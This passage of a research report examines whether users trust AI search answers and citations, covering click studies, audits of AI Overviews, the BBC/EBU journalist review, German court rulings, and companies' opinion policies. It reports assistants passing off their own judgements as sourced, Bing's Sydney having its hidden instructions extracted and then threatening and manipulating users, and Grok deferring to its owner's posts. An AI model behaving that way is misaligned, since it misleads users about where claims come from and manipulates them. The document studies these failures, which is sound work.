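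The students also applied their suspicions of search engines to Copilot. Some wondered whether companies had paid for their links to appear. Many assumed that Copilot favoured Microsoft's own pages, but they didn't much mind, and one called it "just basic business". Nothing the students said suggested that they trusted Copilot more because they already used Microsoft's software. If trust did carry over to Copilot, it seems to have come from web search in general and not from the Microsoft brand.

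### The thyme citation

On matters of fact, the students trusted citations whatever website they linked to. Seymour and colleagues think people take a citation as a sign that an answer is right without giving it much thought. They add that students may be especially likely to do this, because citations in academic papers usually support the text.

One student asked Copilot about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme and judged one of the cited sites reliable because it belonged to an NHS trust. When the interviewer asked what the site was about, it turned out to offer training in how to talk to people in distress, under the mnemonic "Sage and Thyme". The student might never have noticed this without the interviewer's question. The student still thought Copilot's statements were correct, because side effects such as excessive bleeding sounded logical, but began to wonder whether they were true.

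The students knew that AI systems make things up, and many said they would check anything with real consequences. They usually checked by searching the web, often with the kind of search engine they believed had supplied the answer. If Copilot has repeated an error from a popular page, a search may well return the same page. A search should expose an opinion more easily, since a recommendation that Copilot made up won't appear on the pages it cited. But Google now often puts an AI summary above its results, so students who check may get another model's opinion.

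One student credited the assistant with an opinion that came from a web page, which is nearly the opposite of the mistake that matters most here, treating the assistant's own opinion as something found on the web. Copilot had been reporting on current events and would not say that it was taking a side. The student decided that Copilot was not allowed to give an opinion, so it "just sneaks in an article that might reflect" one. The choice of article could slant the answer even if Copilot had no hidden view.

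These interviews are better evidence of how people reason than of how common that reasoning is. The sample was small, young (25 on average) and mostly female, and the version of Copilot they used ran on GPT-4, which is now several generations old. The trip task involved recommendations, but only on matters of taste and convenience, and neither task involved giving a view on anything contested.

A similar study, *Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior*, found more caution. Wardle, Urbani and Wang interviewed 27 people aged 19 to 80 in 2024 as they looked up health questions, including whether St John's wort helps with depression. The participants often skipped Google's AI Overviews and went to the ordinary results. Many used ChatGPT because it was quick and clear, even though they doubted its sources. People may have been more careful because the questions were about health and because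 AI Overviews, which Google introduced during the study, were new. The layout may also matter, since a results page shows other sources directly below the summary, whereas Copilot's sidebar offers only the links in its answer.

### What people click

Removing AI Overviews would hardly change what people click if most people skipped them. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, tested the effect of removing them with 1,065 US adults who installed a browser extension for two weeks in early 2026. The extension randomly assigned 396 people to unchanged Google, 374 to Google without AI Overviews and 295 to AI Mode for every search. Over 95% of people in the first two groups noticed no change or weren't sure.

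| Type of search | Clicks to other websites per search, Overviews visible | Clicks per search, Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Google had an Overview to show | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Overview at the top of the page | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Overview lower down | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| No Overview to show | 0.63 | 0.66 |

The Overviews reduced clicks by 38%, and Agarwal and Sen put the figure at 39.8% in a later article. All of the reduction came from Overviews at the top of the page. But Google decides where to place them, so those searches may also have been easier to answer with a summary. According to PPC Land's account of the revised paper, the effect was clear for people looking for information but not for people trying to buy something or reach a particular site. The estimates for the latter two groups are less certain because they made fewer searches.

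Links inside the Overviews received only about 8% of all clicks. If that share applies to pages with a visible Overview, people followed a citation in about 3% of searches (0.08 × 0.38 = 0.03).

An earlier analysis, Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, found an even lower rate. It covers 68,879 searches by 900 US adults in March 2025. They clicked a link in the AI summary on 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. Pew reran the searches in April to see which produced summaries and recorded no more than three links from each summary, so it may have missed some clicks on citations. Google disputed the findings, calling the method flawed and the set of searches skewed. The comparison between pages with and without summaries is weaker evidence than the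 experiment, because summaries appear more often for longer searches and questions.

### Why fewer clicks do not show belief

Before AI summaries, people mostly clicked a search result to get an answer rather than to check one. When the answer is already on the page, they have less reason to click, whether or not they would have checked anything. These figures therefore don't show that people believe what the summary tells them.

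Agarwal and Sen's figures also have other possible explanations. 72% of searches ended without a visit to another website when Overviews were visible, compared with 54% when the extension hid them. So the Overview replaced at least one visit in about 18 of every 100 searches. Some of those people presumably believed what they read, but others may have doubted it and lost interest, or searched again in different words.

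The experiment can't rule out that many of them searched again. People made about 98 searches each over the two weeks, and Google had an Overview available for roughly 41 of those, so an Overview would have replaced a visit in about seven. The group with visible Overviews made about five more searches per person than the other group, enough to make up for most of those visits. However, the margin of error runs from 22 more searches to 12 fewer, so the true difference could easily be zero.

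Overviews also did not change how people rated Google. After two weeks, people with and without Overviews gave nearly identical ratings for satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding it. This is only weak evidence against a large effect on trust in the search engine, because many participants had already used Google with Overviews for months.

The people whom the extension sent to AI Mode rated the quality of Google's information at 2.9 out of 5, compared with 4.1 in the group that used Google as normal. This suggests that Google's name alone is not enough to win people's trust. But the extension forced AI Mode on them for every search, even when they only wanted to reach a familiar website, and this may have annoyed them whatever they thought of the answers. Many dropped out or found ways around it, and those who stayed were probably more tolerant.

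The AI Mode group also visited other websites less often, 0.36 times per conversation compared with 0.52 times per search in the normal group. A conversation could contain several questions, so the difference per question was probably larger. Agarwal and Sen treat the AI Mode results as exploratory because so many people left.

### Which answers people prefer

Votes can show what people think of an answer, which clicks can't. In spring 2025, the public website run by Miroyan and colleagues collected 24,069 conversations between search assistants and users in 136 countries. Only 19.3% of the requests were for a simple fact. The rest included requests for analysis, recommendations and guidance, which leave more room for an assistant's opinion. The users chose to visit a site for comparing AI models, so they may know more about AI than most people who search the web.

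Voters preferred answers with more citations. They also slightly favoured answers that cited technology sites, community blogs and social media, and were less keen on those that cited Wikipedia. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia's articles are often too broad, or too out of date for questions about recent events. Another possibility is that people who ask for a recommendation want to hear from someone with an opinion. If so, an assistant could satisfy them by quoting other people's views without adding its own.

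Miroyan and colleagues also compared a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro that searched the web with one that did not, in two settings:

| Setting | Preferred the answer from a search assistant | Preferred the answer without search | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat site, citations hidden | 143 | 156 | 245 |
| Search site | 126 | 90 | 99 |

Differences between the two sites may explain why the same kind of answer seems more attractive in a search setting. On the chat site, the two versions of Gemini competed with each other, while on the search site the version without search faced several other search assistants. People also asked different questions on the two sites. The advantage of search was clearest for factual lookups, where live information improves an answer. Removing the citations from half the answers on the search site would have been a better test of whether the setting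 itself matters.

### What people say they trust

Americans who search online are much more likely to trust information from a search engine (70%) than from an AI assistant (28%), according to Search Engine Journal's *Only 28% Of Americans Trust AI Search*. The article reports detailed results from the survey of 2,000 US adults behind YouGov's *How is AI changing the way people search for information?* (2026). The gap may be smaller elsewhere, because Americans used AI for search less than people in any of the other 18 countries where YouGov asked.

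So the assistant could gain a lot of trust from the search engine if people see the two as one product. But YouGov asked about AI assistants and search engines separately, and an AI Overview could count as either. People may trust it more if they think of it as part of Google than if they think of it as AI.

Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results* reports an August 2025 survey of 5,153 US adults. Among those who had seen AI summaries, 53% had at least some trust in the information, but only 6% trusted it a lot, while 46% had little or no trust.

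Pew's figure of 53% lies between YouGov's figures for AI assistants and search engines, as one would expect if AI summaries gained trust from the search page. This is weak evidence, because the surveys used different questions, Pew asked only people who had seen summaries, and "some trust" is a low threshold. A firmer conclusion would require a survey that asked the same people the same question about a chatbot, an AI summary and ordinary search results.

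Pew Research Center's newest figures measure whether people read AI summaries, not whether they trust them. Pew surveyed 5,119 US adults in February for *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Pew's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* (2026) reports that 60% said they ever read the summaries at the top of search results, 30% said they didn't and 10% were not sure.

Trust in AI answers is lower still for news. The Reuters Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, surveys people in 48 countries and territories about news each year. In 2026, 20% trusted AI answers and 37% trusted the news in general, according to iMEdD Lab, part of a Greek journalism organisation. This 17-point gap is much smaller than YouGov's 42-point gap, but it compares AI answers with news in general rather than with search engines.

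In the Reuters Institute's survey across 27 countries, 4% of respondents always or often click through to news sources that chatbots cite, compared with 19% for search engines. The 4% figure is easy to misread because most respondents probably don't use chatbots for news and so have nothing to click. If only one respondent in ten used a chatbot for news, for example, 4% of all respondents would be 40% of those users.

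People who use AI a lot may trust it even without a search engine. *Personality over Precision* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2025) surveyed 173 US adults who had used both ChatGPT and Google.

| Average rating out of 5 | Used both every day (113 people) | Used Google every day, ChatGPT less often (60 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Google is trustworthy | 4.17 | 4.00 |
| ChatGPT is trustworthy | 4.30 | 3.47 |
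| ChatGPT has a personality or human-like qualities | 3.97 | 3.03 |
| Would prefer ChatGPT because it is human-like, despite incorrect or misleading information | 3.52 | 2.72 |

People who used both ChatGPT and Google daily trusted ChatGPT at least as much as Google, so their trust in ChatGPT doesn't seem to come from the search engine. Frequent use may have built that trust, or people who already trusted ChatGPT may have used it more. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish between these explanations.

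The question about accepting errors in return for a human-like assistant may not show that people would give up accuracy for a persona, because it covers two things at once. People who prefer ChatGPT because it is faster and don't care how human it seems would have no good way to answer. People who say they would put up with misleading information also might not do so if an actual answer misled them about something important.

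### Why doubt does not always lead to checking

It may seem odd that so many people say they distrust AI answers while so few open the links. But whether checking is worthwhile depends on more than trust. If checking always reveals an error, it makes sense when

p × L > c

where p is the chance that the answer is wrong, L is the cost of acting on a wrong answer and c is the cost of checking. Suppose it takes two minutes to read a source. Someone who thinks a film fact has a 40% chance of being wrong, and would lose the equivalent of one minute if it were, has no reason to check (0.4 × 1 is less than 2). If a wrong answer about medicine would cost the equivalent of 1,000 minutes, it would be worth checking even with a 5% chance of error (0.05 × 1,000 = 50). The person who trusts the answer less is then the one who doesn't check.

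Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that trust in AI search answers depends on the subject. Many people said they check answers about health or politics and treat the AI's answer as a first step. People who trusted AI answers cited speed, convenience and the large amount of information that AI brings together. Someone who sees an answer as a digest of many sources could easily mistake the assistant's own opinion for the general view.

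Distrust of AI information also seems to make little difference to clicking. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, people who had rated their trust in AI information at 3 or lower out of 5 clicked 0.19 fewer links per search when Overviews were visible, compared with a reduction of about 0.27 for people with more trust. The difference between the groups could be due to chance, although the data also fit an effect almost twice as large among the more trusting people.

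People may also check less than they say. In YouGov's survey, 22% of people who search with AI said they most often click the links after getting an answer, and only 17% said they typically stop at the answer. If "most often" means more than half the time, those 22% alone would produce clicks on at least 11% of answers. Pew recorded clicks on 1% of visits to pages with AI summaries. Part of the gap may come from the difference in products, since someone who opens a chatbot to research a question is probably more interested in the sources than someone who comes across a summary on Google. But some of it probably comes from people describing how they think they ought to search.

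Survey respondents were asked about trust in "information", so they may have had facts in mind when they answered. Opinions are harder to check than facts, and someone who asks an assistant whether to ban cars may be doing so to avoid weighing the arguments.

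## What search assistants present as sourced: audits, incidents and court rulings

If few readers check an answer, it matters a lot whether the product keeps opinions and sources apart. To audit this, journalists have read answers and judged whether opinions look like facts, and researchers have compared answers with the pages they cite. Both methods miss some of the cases that matter here.

### What journalists found

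The study that addresses opinion most directly is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Journalists rated 2,709 answers in 14 languages, marking each as having no issues, some issues or significant issues on several criteria.

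One criterion was whether the answer clearly distinguished opinion from fact and credited opinions to the right people. On this, 6% of answers had significant issues, and the four assistants scored about the same. Another was "editorialization", which means adding words that imply a point of view and aren't in the cited source. The journalists checked for this only in the 2,221 answers that referred to their own broadcaster's content, and found 141 significant cases, also about 6%. Gemini's rate was 11%, which works out to about 62 of the 141 cases and leaves an average of about 5% for the other three.

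Most of the problems found under the first criterion were other people's opinions presented without attribution. When Czech Radio asked what NATO does, Copilot stated as fact that membership provides "the best security guarantees in modern history". The source was an interview with the politician Alexandr Vondra. Gemini made a different mistake when Sweden's SVT asked whether Viktor Orbán was a dictator. Its answer referred to "critics, including SVT", which presented the broadcaster as one of the critics whose views it reports.

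Editorialization, in which an assistant adds a judgement that no cited page contains, is closer to an assistant's opinion. Perplexity wrote that Donald Trump had calculated his tariffs with a "politically motivated formula" and cited two pages from the German broadcaster ZDF, neither of which described it that way. ChatGPT called Trump's methods "simplistic, even flawed" and attributed the description to Belgium's RTBF, which had used neither word.

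In another answer, ChatGPT ended with an unlinked summary that mentioned "exaggerated figures" and "a controversial calculation method". Almost everything above it drew on Radio France, and BBC/EBU warn that users might think the conclusion came from Radio France too. So real products do place unsourced sentences near citations that could lend them weight, but nobody asked readers whether they make that mistake.

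The 6% figures are hard to generalise. Few ordinary users ask an assistant to rely on a named broadcaster, and the request may have made assistants more likely to credit that broadcaster falsely. But opinions that the assistants attributed to other sources didn't count as editorialization. The journalists may also have differed in strictness. Each broadcaster rated only about 120 answers, and the share that presented opinions as facts ranged from 1% to 17%. If the true rate were 6% everywhere, chance alone would almost never produce 17%.

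Problems with opinion were also much rarer than problems with sources. Of all answers, 31% had significant sourcing issues, including claims the cited source did not support and answers with no links, and 45% had a significant issue of some kind. In the BBC's own tests, the share of answers with significant issues had fallen from 51% in an earlier round to 37%. Advanced Television's *Study* (2025) reported that the EBU was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no 2026 round appears to have been published.

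### What "unsupported" means

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) is the largest check of answers against their sources. Its team, which is not the one that tested one-sided summaries about raw milk, ran 55,393 trending searches on Google over 40 days in March and April 2026 and collected 7,583 AI Overviews. A language model split the Overviews into single factual claims, compared each claim with the text of all the pages that the Overview cited, and gave it one of five labels.

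| Label | Meaning | Share of 98,020 claims | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page states it directly | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for *Sinners* |
| Vague | The pages support it only loosely | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars would end at about 10:30 p.m. |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages disagree | 1.4% | The film *Good Grief* dates from 2024 |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon |
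| Omitted | No cited page mentions it | 7.0% | A company called AXS sells tickets for the Coachella festival |

The last three labels add up to 11.0% of claims. After settling their few disagreements, two human annotators agreed with 98 of the 100 verdicts they rechecked. Of the Overviews, 42% had no unsupported claims, while 205 had more unsupported claims than supported ones.

The true rate may be lower because Xu and colleagues could not read cited pages on social media and video sites. If those pages supported every incorrect or omitted claim in the Overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather answers also did badly because Google took temperatures from live data, and the numbers had changed by the time the researchers read the cited forecast pages, so a true claim could count as unsupported.

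The model extracted only factual claims to check, so "unsupported" does not mean "opinion". It would probably have skipped a sentence such as "I'd go ahead with a ban", and an Overview could have scored 100% and still included advice that no page gives. About half of the searches were about sport, and Google showed Overviews for only 7.5% of searches on politics, compared with 13.7% overall. The sample therefore contains few of the contested questions on which an assistant might take sides.

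It helps to separate two distinctions that are easy to run together:

| | A cited page states it | No cited page states it |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Coogler's Oscar | AXS sells Coachella tickets |
| Opinion | NATO offers the best security guarantees in modern history | Trump's tariff methods were "simplistic, even flawed" |

The 11% figure mostly covers the top right-hand box. The broadcasters' criterion on opinion and fact mostly caught cases in the bottom left. A check for support would usually pass these cases. Vondra, for example, did praise NATO in the cited interview. Editorialization belongs in the bottom right, with the assistant's own opinions, but the broadcasters counted it only when an answer drew on the broadcasters' content. Nobody appears to have measured how often search assistants put their own opinions among cited facts.

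### Medical advice with a link beside it

*Does the Citation Matter?*, the September 2026 audit of medical Overviews, gets a little closer to that bottom right-hand box because it checked whole statements, including advice. One parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head. The Overview included advice to keep the child awake, with its own citation, but none of the pages cited for it gave that instruction. Readers would have had good reason to think the search had found this advice.

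After correcting for errors by their checking software, the auditors estimated that cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements they could score. The spring audit's figure was 89%, but the difference doesn't show that Overviews got worse over the summer. The medical questions came from a benchmark for chatbots and averaged 44 words, so they were much harder than trending searches. The audits also scored different units of text, which affects the result. If a sentence contains three facts, each with an 89% chance of support, the chance that the whole sentence has support is about 70% (0.89³, if the facts are independent). The spring audit also accepted support from any page that the Overview cited, while *Does the Citation Matter?* looked for it in the pages attached to the statement.

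Another 20.8% of all statements were factual but had no citation, and 327 of the 3,481 Overviews cited nothing. Overviews without citations were more common for high-risk questions (17.6%) than for low-risk ones (6.4%), although the difference was smaller when the auditors looked only at short questions. Overviews with and without citations scored about the same against doctors' criteria for a good answer.

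One of several explanations the auditors suggest for this is that the model may write an answer first and then look for pages that match it. The links would then show where a reader can find something similar, not where the answer came from. The audit can't establish whether this happens. If it does, sourced statements are harder to distinguish from the assistant's own views, even when a cited page supports the sentence, because the page may have played no part in producing it.

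### When the sources bring the slant

An answer can match its sources and still pass on their slant, so the choice of sources matters too. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, put 30 questions to nine AI systems in July 2025 and collected 1,517 references. They scored each reference from 1 to 4 on how current, relevant, authoritative, accurate and objective it was. ChatGPT and Claude scored highest, averaging 15.48 out of 20, and Tencent's Hunyuan-TurboS scored lowest, averaging 11.65.

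These scores describe the cited pages but don't measure whether a page supports the sentence that cites it, so they can't be compared with the 11% or the 56.7%. The totals can also mislead. In one example, a social media post gets 1 for authority and 2 for accuracy but scores 14 overall because it is recent, on topic and fairly objective. One author did the scoring and settled the scores with the other, so small differences between systems may not mean much.

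When Ouyang and Narechania repeated the questions in new chats, Claude gave exactly ten references every time, which they think reflects a fixed setting. DeepSeek averaged 2.1 references. Users in Miroyan's study tended to prefer answers with more citations, so a system that always gives ten could look thorough regardless of how much evidence a question needs.

*Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2025) found no clear evidence that four assistants cited more unreliable sources to users who believed a false claim than to users who were checking it. The researchers played both kinds of user, asking about 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked. GPT-4o showed the largest difference, with 2.7% of its rated sources unreliable for believers and 1.8% for users checking the claim, which was within the margins of error.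 About one in seven conversations with GPT-4o or GPT-5 cited at least one disinformation site, compared with about one in 28 with Perplexity.

The wording of a search seems to matter more for Google's summaries. For *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories*, Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam collected a week of results in January 2026 on "chemtrails" and on "15-minute cities", an urban planning idea that some people believe is a plot to control residents. Searches that used conspiracy theorists' terms produced noticeably different Overviews. Most of these rejected the theories, though often in a single phrase. But on 15-minute cities, 12.5% of the Overviews presented false claims as one side of a legitimate debate.

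Checking sentences one by one might not reveal this problem, because each sentence about what "critics" believe could accurately report some web page even if the model introduced the comparison that puts the two sides on a similar footing. A Google spokesperson told The Conversation, the news site that first published the researchers' article, that Overviews "aim to match content from the web to the words in your query". If so, the slant comes from the web and the user's query, but the model still generated the way it was presented.

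### Bing's "Sydney"

Audits count ordinary answers. Two well-known incidents show what happened when a search product's persona gave opinions openly, and how the companies reacted.

Microsoft opened a chat version of Bing to testers on 7 February 2023. Within days, users got it to reveal its hidden instructions, which referred to it by the code name Sydney. Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, published some of these instructions on Twitter, then asked the chatbot what it knew about him and for its honest opinion of him. It searched the web and gave a largely accurate description of him, including his posts about its instructions. It also called him a threat to its security and privacy.

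That answer clearly combined retrieved facts with a persona's judgement, and the judgement depended on the search because the chatbot had found his posts online. A conversation with Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, became more famous but had much less to do with search. Over about two hours, the chatbot declared its love for Roose and argued that he should leave his wife.

Microsoft blamed long conversations, which it said could confuse the model or lead it to adopt a user's tone. On 17 February it limited users to five questions per conversation and 50 a day. It began to relax the limits a few days later, and in March it let users choose between creative, balanced and precise styles. These changes restricted the persona but did not show users which parts of an answer came from the web.

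Neither von Hagen nor Roose seems to have mistaken these outbursts for search results. They published them because they found them alarming. An opinion this strange may be less likely to pass as a finding than a calm remark that a tariff formula is "flawed".

### Grok searches for its owner's views

In the second incident, the opinion came from the search. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, and users soon noticed that when they asked for its view on a contested subject, it sometimes looked up what Elon Musk had said before answering. Simon Willison, a British programmer, asked Grok which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and demanded a one-word answer. The steps shown on screen included a search for Musk's posts on the conflict, and Grok answered "Israel". When the AI researcher Jeremy Howard asked a similar question, he counted 64 citations, 54 of them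 about Musk.

Willison obtained Grok's hidden instructions and found no direction to consult Musk. For controversial subjects, they included a direction to look for sources representing all sides. He suspected that the model had connected a question about its own opinion with the company that made it, and the company with its owner. In one test, asking whom "one" should support, instead of whom "you" support, produced a very different result. This one test is weak evidence that addressing the assistant as a character changed what it searched for.

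xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July. When someone asked "What do you think?", the company wrote, the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, and then searched for what xAI or Musk might have said. xAI changed the instructions so that Grok would answer from its own independent analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

A reader who saw only the word "Israel" would naturally have taken it for the assistant's opinion, although it may have come from somebody's posts. Checking the links would have corrected that impression, so the citations were informative in this case. But they were a poor guide to how much research lay behind the answer, because dozens of them led back to one man's views. The change to the instructions removed Musk's special role, but it also made Grok's opinions harder to trace to a person.

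### Whose statement is it? The Munich ruling

Two German courts have decided who is responsible for what an AI answer states. LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, ruled on 28 May in a case that a publishing house and one of its subsidiaries brought against Google. In January, someone had searched for the publisher's online shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview began with "Yes" and stated that the business was known for dubious practices. It listed the supposed features of the scam and gave advice on what to do. The first source it cited was a law firm's article that did not mention the publishers.

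Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information, so it should be liable only once it knew of an obvious violation. German courts had applied that rule to ordinary search results. The Munich court decided that the Overviews were Google's own statements because they had their own wording and structure and contained claims that none of the linked pages made, such as a connection between the publishers and other companies. The court also noted that the publishers could not sue the linked websites over claims those websites had never made. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes the falsehood as ordinary but the theory of liability as unusual.

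Google also argued that users could check the information because the links show where it comes from, and that people know they shouldn't trust AI blindly. The court accepted that users may be able to check but held that this does not excuse a false statement. It compared the Overview to a newspaper's front page, which has to be lawful even for people who read nothing else. The Overview made sense by itself and had no sign that it might be unreliable, so users normally had no reason to look further. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to read every link.

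The court found no prominent warning in the text of the Overview, so the judgment doesn't settle what difference one would make. But its reasoning suggests that a warning alone would not be enough, because the court did not accept the chance to discover an error as a defence for publishing it.

LG München I also had to separate fact from opinion, because German law protects opinions more strongly than false statements of fact. It treated the line about dubious practices as an opinion because it mixed a factual claim with an evaluation. The court still banned the line, partly because it rested on the false connection with other companies. It also gave less weight to Google's interest in free speech because the opinion came from an algorithm and did not express anybody's conviction. Google therefore had to answer for the opinion as its own, without the full protection a person expressing it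 might have had.

The publishers also asked the court to ban the claim that they sold subscriptions in a dubious way, but they lost on this point because neither Overview contained it. The court called it at most a conclusion that readers might draw for themselves, and German law doesn't prohibit a statement on that basis. A reader's mistaken belief about where an opinion came from would be even harder to sue over.

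### The Hamburg order on Grok

The regional court in Hamburg issued an order against xAI on 23 September 2025 over a reply that Grok's account on X had posted to a user in August (LG Hamburg, 2025). The case was unrelated to Grok's searches for Musk's views. The reply listed German organisations that supposedly depended on state funding, and claimed that one of them, the campaigning association Campact, got a high share of its money from the federal government. It ended by naming a television news programme and parliamentary reports as sources. Campact denied receiving any state money, and xAI offered no evidence to the contrary.

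The court held that xAI had adopted the statement by presenting it on Grok's account. It also rejected the idea that people discount what they read because an AI wrote it, reasoning that users will give Grok's statements special factual weight since Grok describes them as based on facts. On this view, a product's claims about itself can add to its authority, and the "AI" label does not take that authority away. The court issued the order without a hearing, gave about a page of reasons, and did not discuss whether users could have checked the claim.

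Neither court had evidence about real readers. LG München I asked how a reasonable average user would understand the Overview, and LG Hamburg referred to an average recipient of the post. Judges apply these legal standards by reading the text. The Munich court's view that users have little reason to check fits the low click rates on citations in AI summaries. The Hamburg court's view that people give an AI's statements special weight fits less well with surveys in which most people express limited trust in AI answers. Like the Sydney and Grok incidents, the rulings establish what the products published, but not how many users believed it or what they thought its source was.

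Both decisions were also provisional. Google said in June 2026 that it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026), and no appeal decision appears to have followed by early December. In a statement added to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), the company maintained that Overviews are designed to "reflect" information already on the web.

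## Wording that marks or withholds an assistant's opinion

If courts treat an AI answer as the company's own statement, the company has good reason to control how its assistant words opinions. An assistant can decline to give an opinion, set out several views, report a view and name who holds it, or give its own view and mark it as such. The table applies each of these policies to the judgement and the recommendation in the invented car-ban answer. The two organisations are also invented.

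| Policy | "Cleaner air matters more than longer journeys for drivers." | "I'd go ahead with a ban, starting with the streets around the market." |
|---|---|---|
| Decline | "How to weigh cleaner air against longer journeys is for you and your city to decide." | "I won't recommend for or against a ban." |
| Set out several views | "Supporters give more weight to cleaner air, and opponents to drivers' time." | "Some people want a full ban, some would close only the streets around the market, and others would leave the centre open." |
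| Name who holds the view | "The residents' group Clear Streets argues that cleaner air matters more than drivers' time." (link to the group) | "It wants a ban that starts around the market. The Market Traders' Association opposes any ban." (link to each) |
| Give a marked opinion | "In my own view, which none of the linked pages states, cleaner air matters more than longer journeys." | "I'd go ahead with a ban, starting around the market, but someone who cares more about drivers' time could reasonably disagree." |

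In the original answer, "I'd" hints that the recommendation is the assistant's own, but the judgement has no such wording and reads like a fact.

All four versions leave the rest of the answer unchanged, including the forecast that a ban would clean the air about as much as one did in another city. A policy on opinions can miss this kind of inference because it looks factual.

### Where the rules come from

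The most detailed public rules are in OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI (2025) told its models never to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own. It counted both "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints" and refusing to engage with controversial topics as steering. Models were to take an objective point of view by default, but users and outside developers could change that default.

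OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list no change to the Model Spec's rules on opinions in the updates of December 2025 and August 2026. A larger rewrite followed on 29 October 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the model can take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively, and should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. The writer Mowshowitz (2026) compared the versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged the new one similar to the old in philosophy and practice.

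Google's stated aim for AI Mode, to avoid taking a position on disputed topics, is much less detailed. Microsoft released a 37-page draft code of conduct for its models in September 2026, but the company intends it to guide development in 2027 and beyond (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). The draft therefore doesn't explain how Copilot words its answers now.

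### Declining to give an opinion

An assistant that refuses to give an opinion can show readers that a question depends on values, as long as it gives that as its reason. Refusing also leaves out the opinion that readers might mistake for a search result. Google's aim for AI Mode suggests this policy, and Copilot did something similar when it would not tell a student in Seymour's study that it was taking a side.

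OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec gives an example in which a user asks whether the assistant believes in affirmative action. One reply it treats as acceptable is that the assistant has no opinions on the subject but can present varying perspectives. A reader could take this to mean that whatever follows is neutral, which the assistant can't guarantee. A refusal such as "I won't recommend for or against a ban" is safer because it describes only what the assistant will do.

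A refusal can also come with advice. When a user asks whether to buy stock in a company called Acme, the assistant in OpenAI's sample reply declines to give direct financial advice, but adds that broad index funds serve most people's financial goals better than individual stocks. Many financial advisers would agree, but the remark weighs against buying Acme, and readers who have just seen a refusal may not notice the recommendation.

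Refusing to give an opinion can also be unhelpful. Someone who wants help choosing a laptop gains little from hearing that the choice is theirs. An assistant that won't discuss a subject at all leaves the reader with whatever view they already had. OpenAI called such a refusal "itself a form of agenda", though its rule was about avoiding a topic, not about withholding an opinion while discussing it.

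### Setting out several views

Withholding an opinion was OpenAI's default for most moral questions in 2025. In the sample reply to "Should taxes be increased on the wealthy?", the assistant describes the revenue that higher taxes could raise, then the risk that they discourage investment, and gives no verdict. Anthropic similarly asks Claude, in the constitution it published in January 2026, not to volunteer opinions on hot-button issues by default. In August, Willison (2026) quoted the instructions for Claude Opus 5, which tell the model to treat questions about export controls like other current political topics and give "a fair, accurate account rather than sharing personal opinions".

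Readers learn what the main positions are and why people hold them, but often not who holds each one or how many people do. Two paragraphs of equal length can make a fringe claim look like half of a serious debate, as happened in some of the AI Overviews on 15-minute cities.

OpenAI tried to prevent this by telling the model to give each view space in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it, and to avoid false neutrality where there is no real dispute. For example, the model should say plainly that slavery is wrong, and the approved answer to "Should tall people be allowed to play sports?" is "Yes, of course they should!" These rules make sense, but they require the model to judge how much support a view has and whether a dispute is real. If it judges that most experts favour car bans, it might give supporters three sentences and opponents one, and the reader wouldn't see why.

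The model also chooses which views to include. An answer that contrasts a full ban with no change leaves out the option of charging drivers to enter the centre. A reader who has never heard of such charges can't tell that anything is missing.

### Naming who holds a view

When an assistant attributes an opinion, the reader learns who holds it, can open the cited page to check the wording, and can ask what that person or group has to gain. If Copilot had credited the praise of NATO's security guarantees to Alexandr Vondra, Czech Radio's readers would have known that it came from a politician.

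In 2025 OpenAI told its models to avoid subjective terms on sensitive topics unless they were quoting directly or citing specific sources. One of its examples is about the jirga, a traditional council of elders in Afghanistan and Pakistan. In the unacceptable answer, the assistant explains what a jirga is, then adds that jirgas "should likely be supplanted by modern courts". In the acceptable answer, it mentions that some rulings have drawn criticism for conflicting with national law or human rights standards. This is better, but it doesn't identify the critics.

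Vague attribution can be worse than none. In another unacceptable answer, the assistant tells a user that adopting a dog from a shelter "is often considered the better choice". OpenAI objected to the moralistic tone of the full answer, but the phrase also suggests a widespread view without naming anyone who holds it. A user could easily mistake the assistant's own preference for something it had found.

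xAI's direction that Grok 4 look for sources on all sides of a controversy came close to this policy. But Fortune (2025) reported that xAI also told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". The second instruction gives the model a reason to discount one kind of source before it has read any. A reader who saw a list of named views would not know that.

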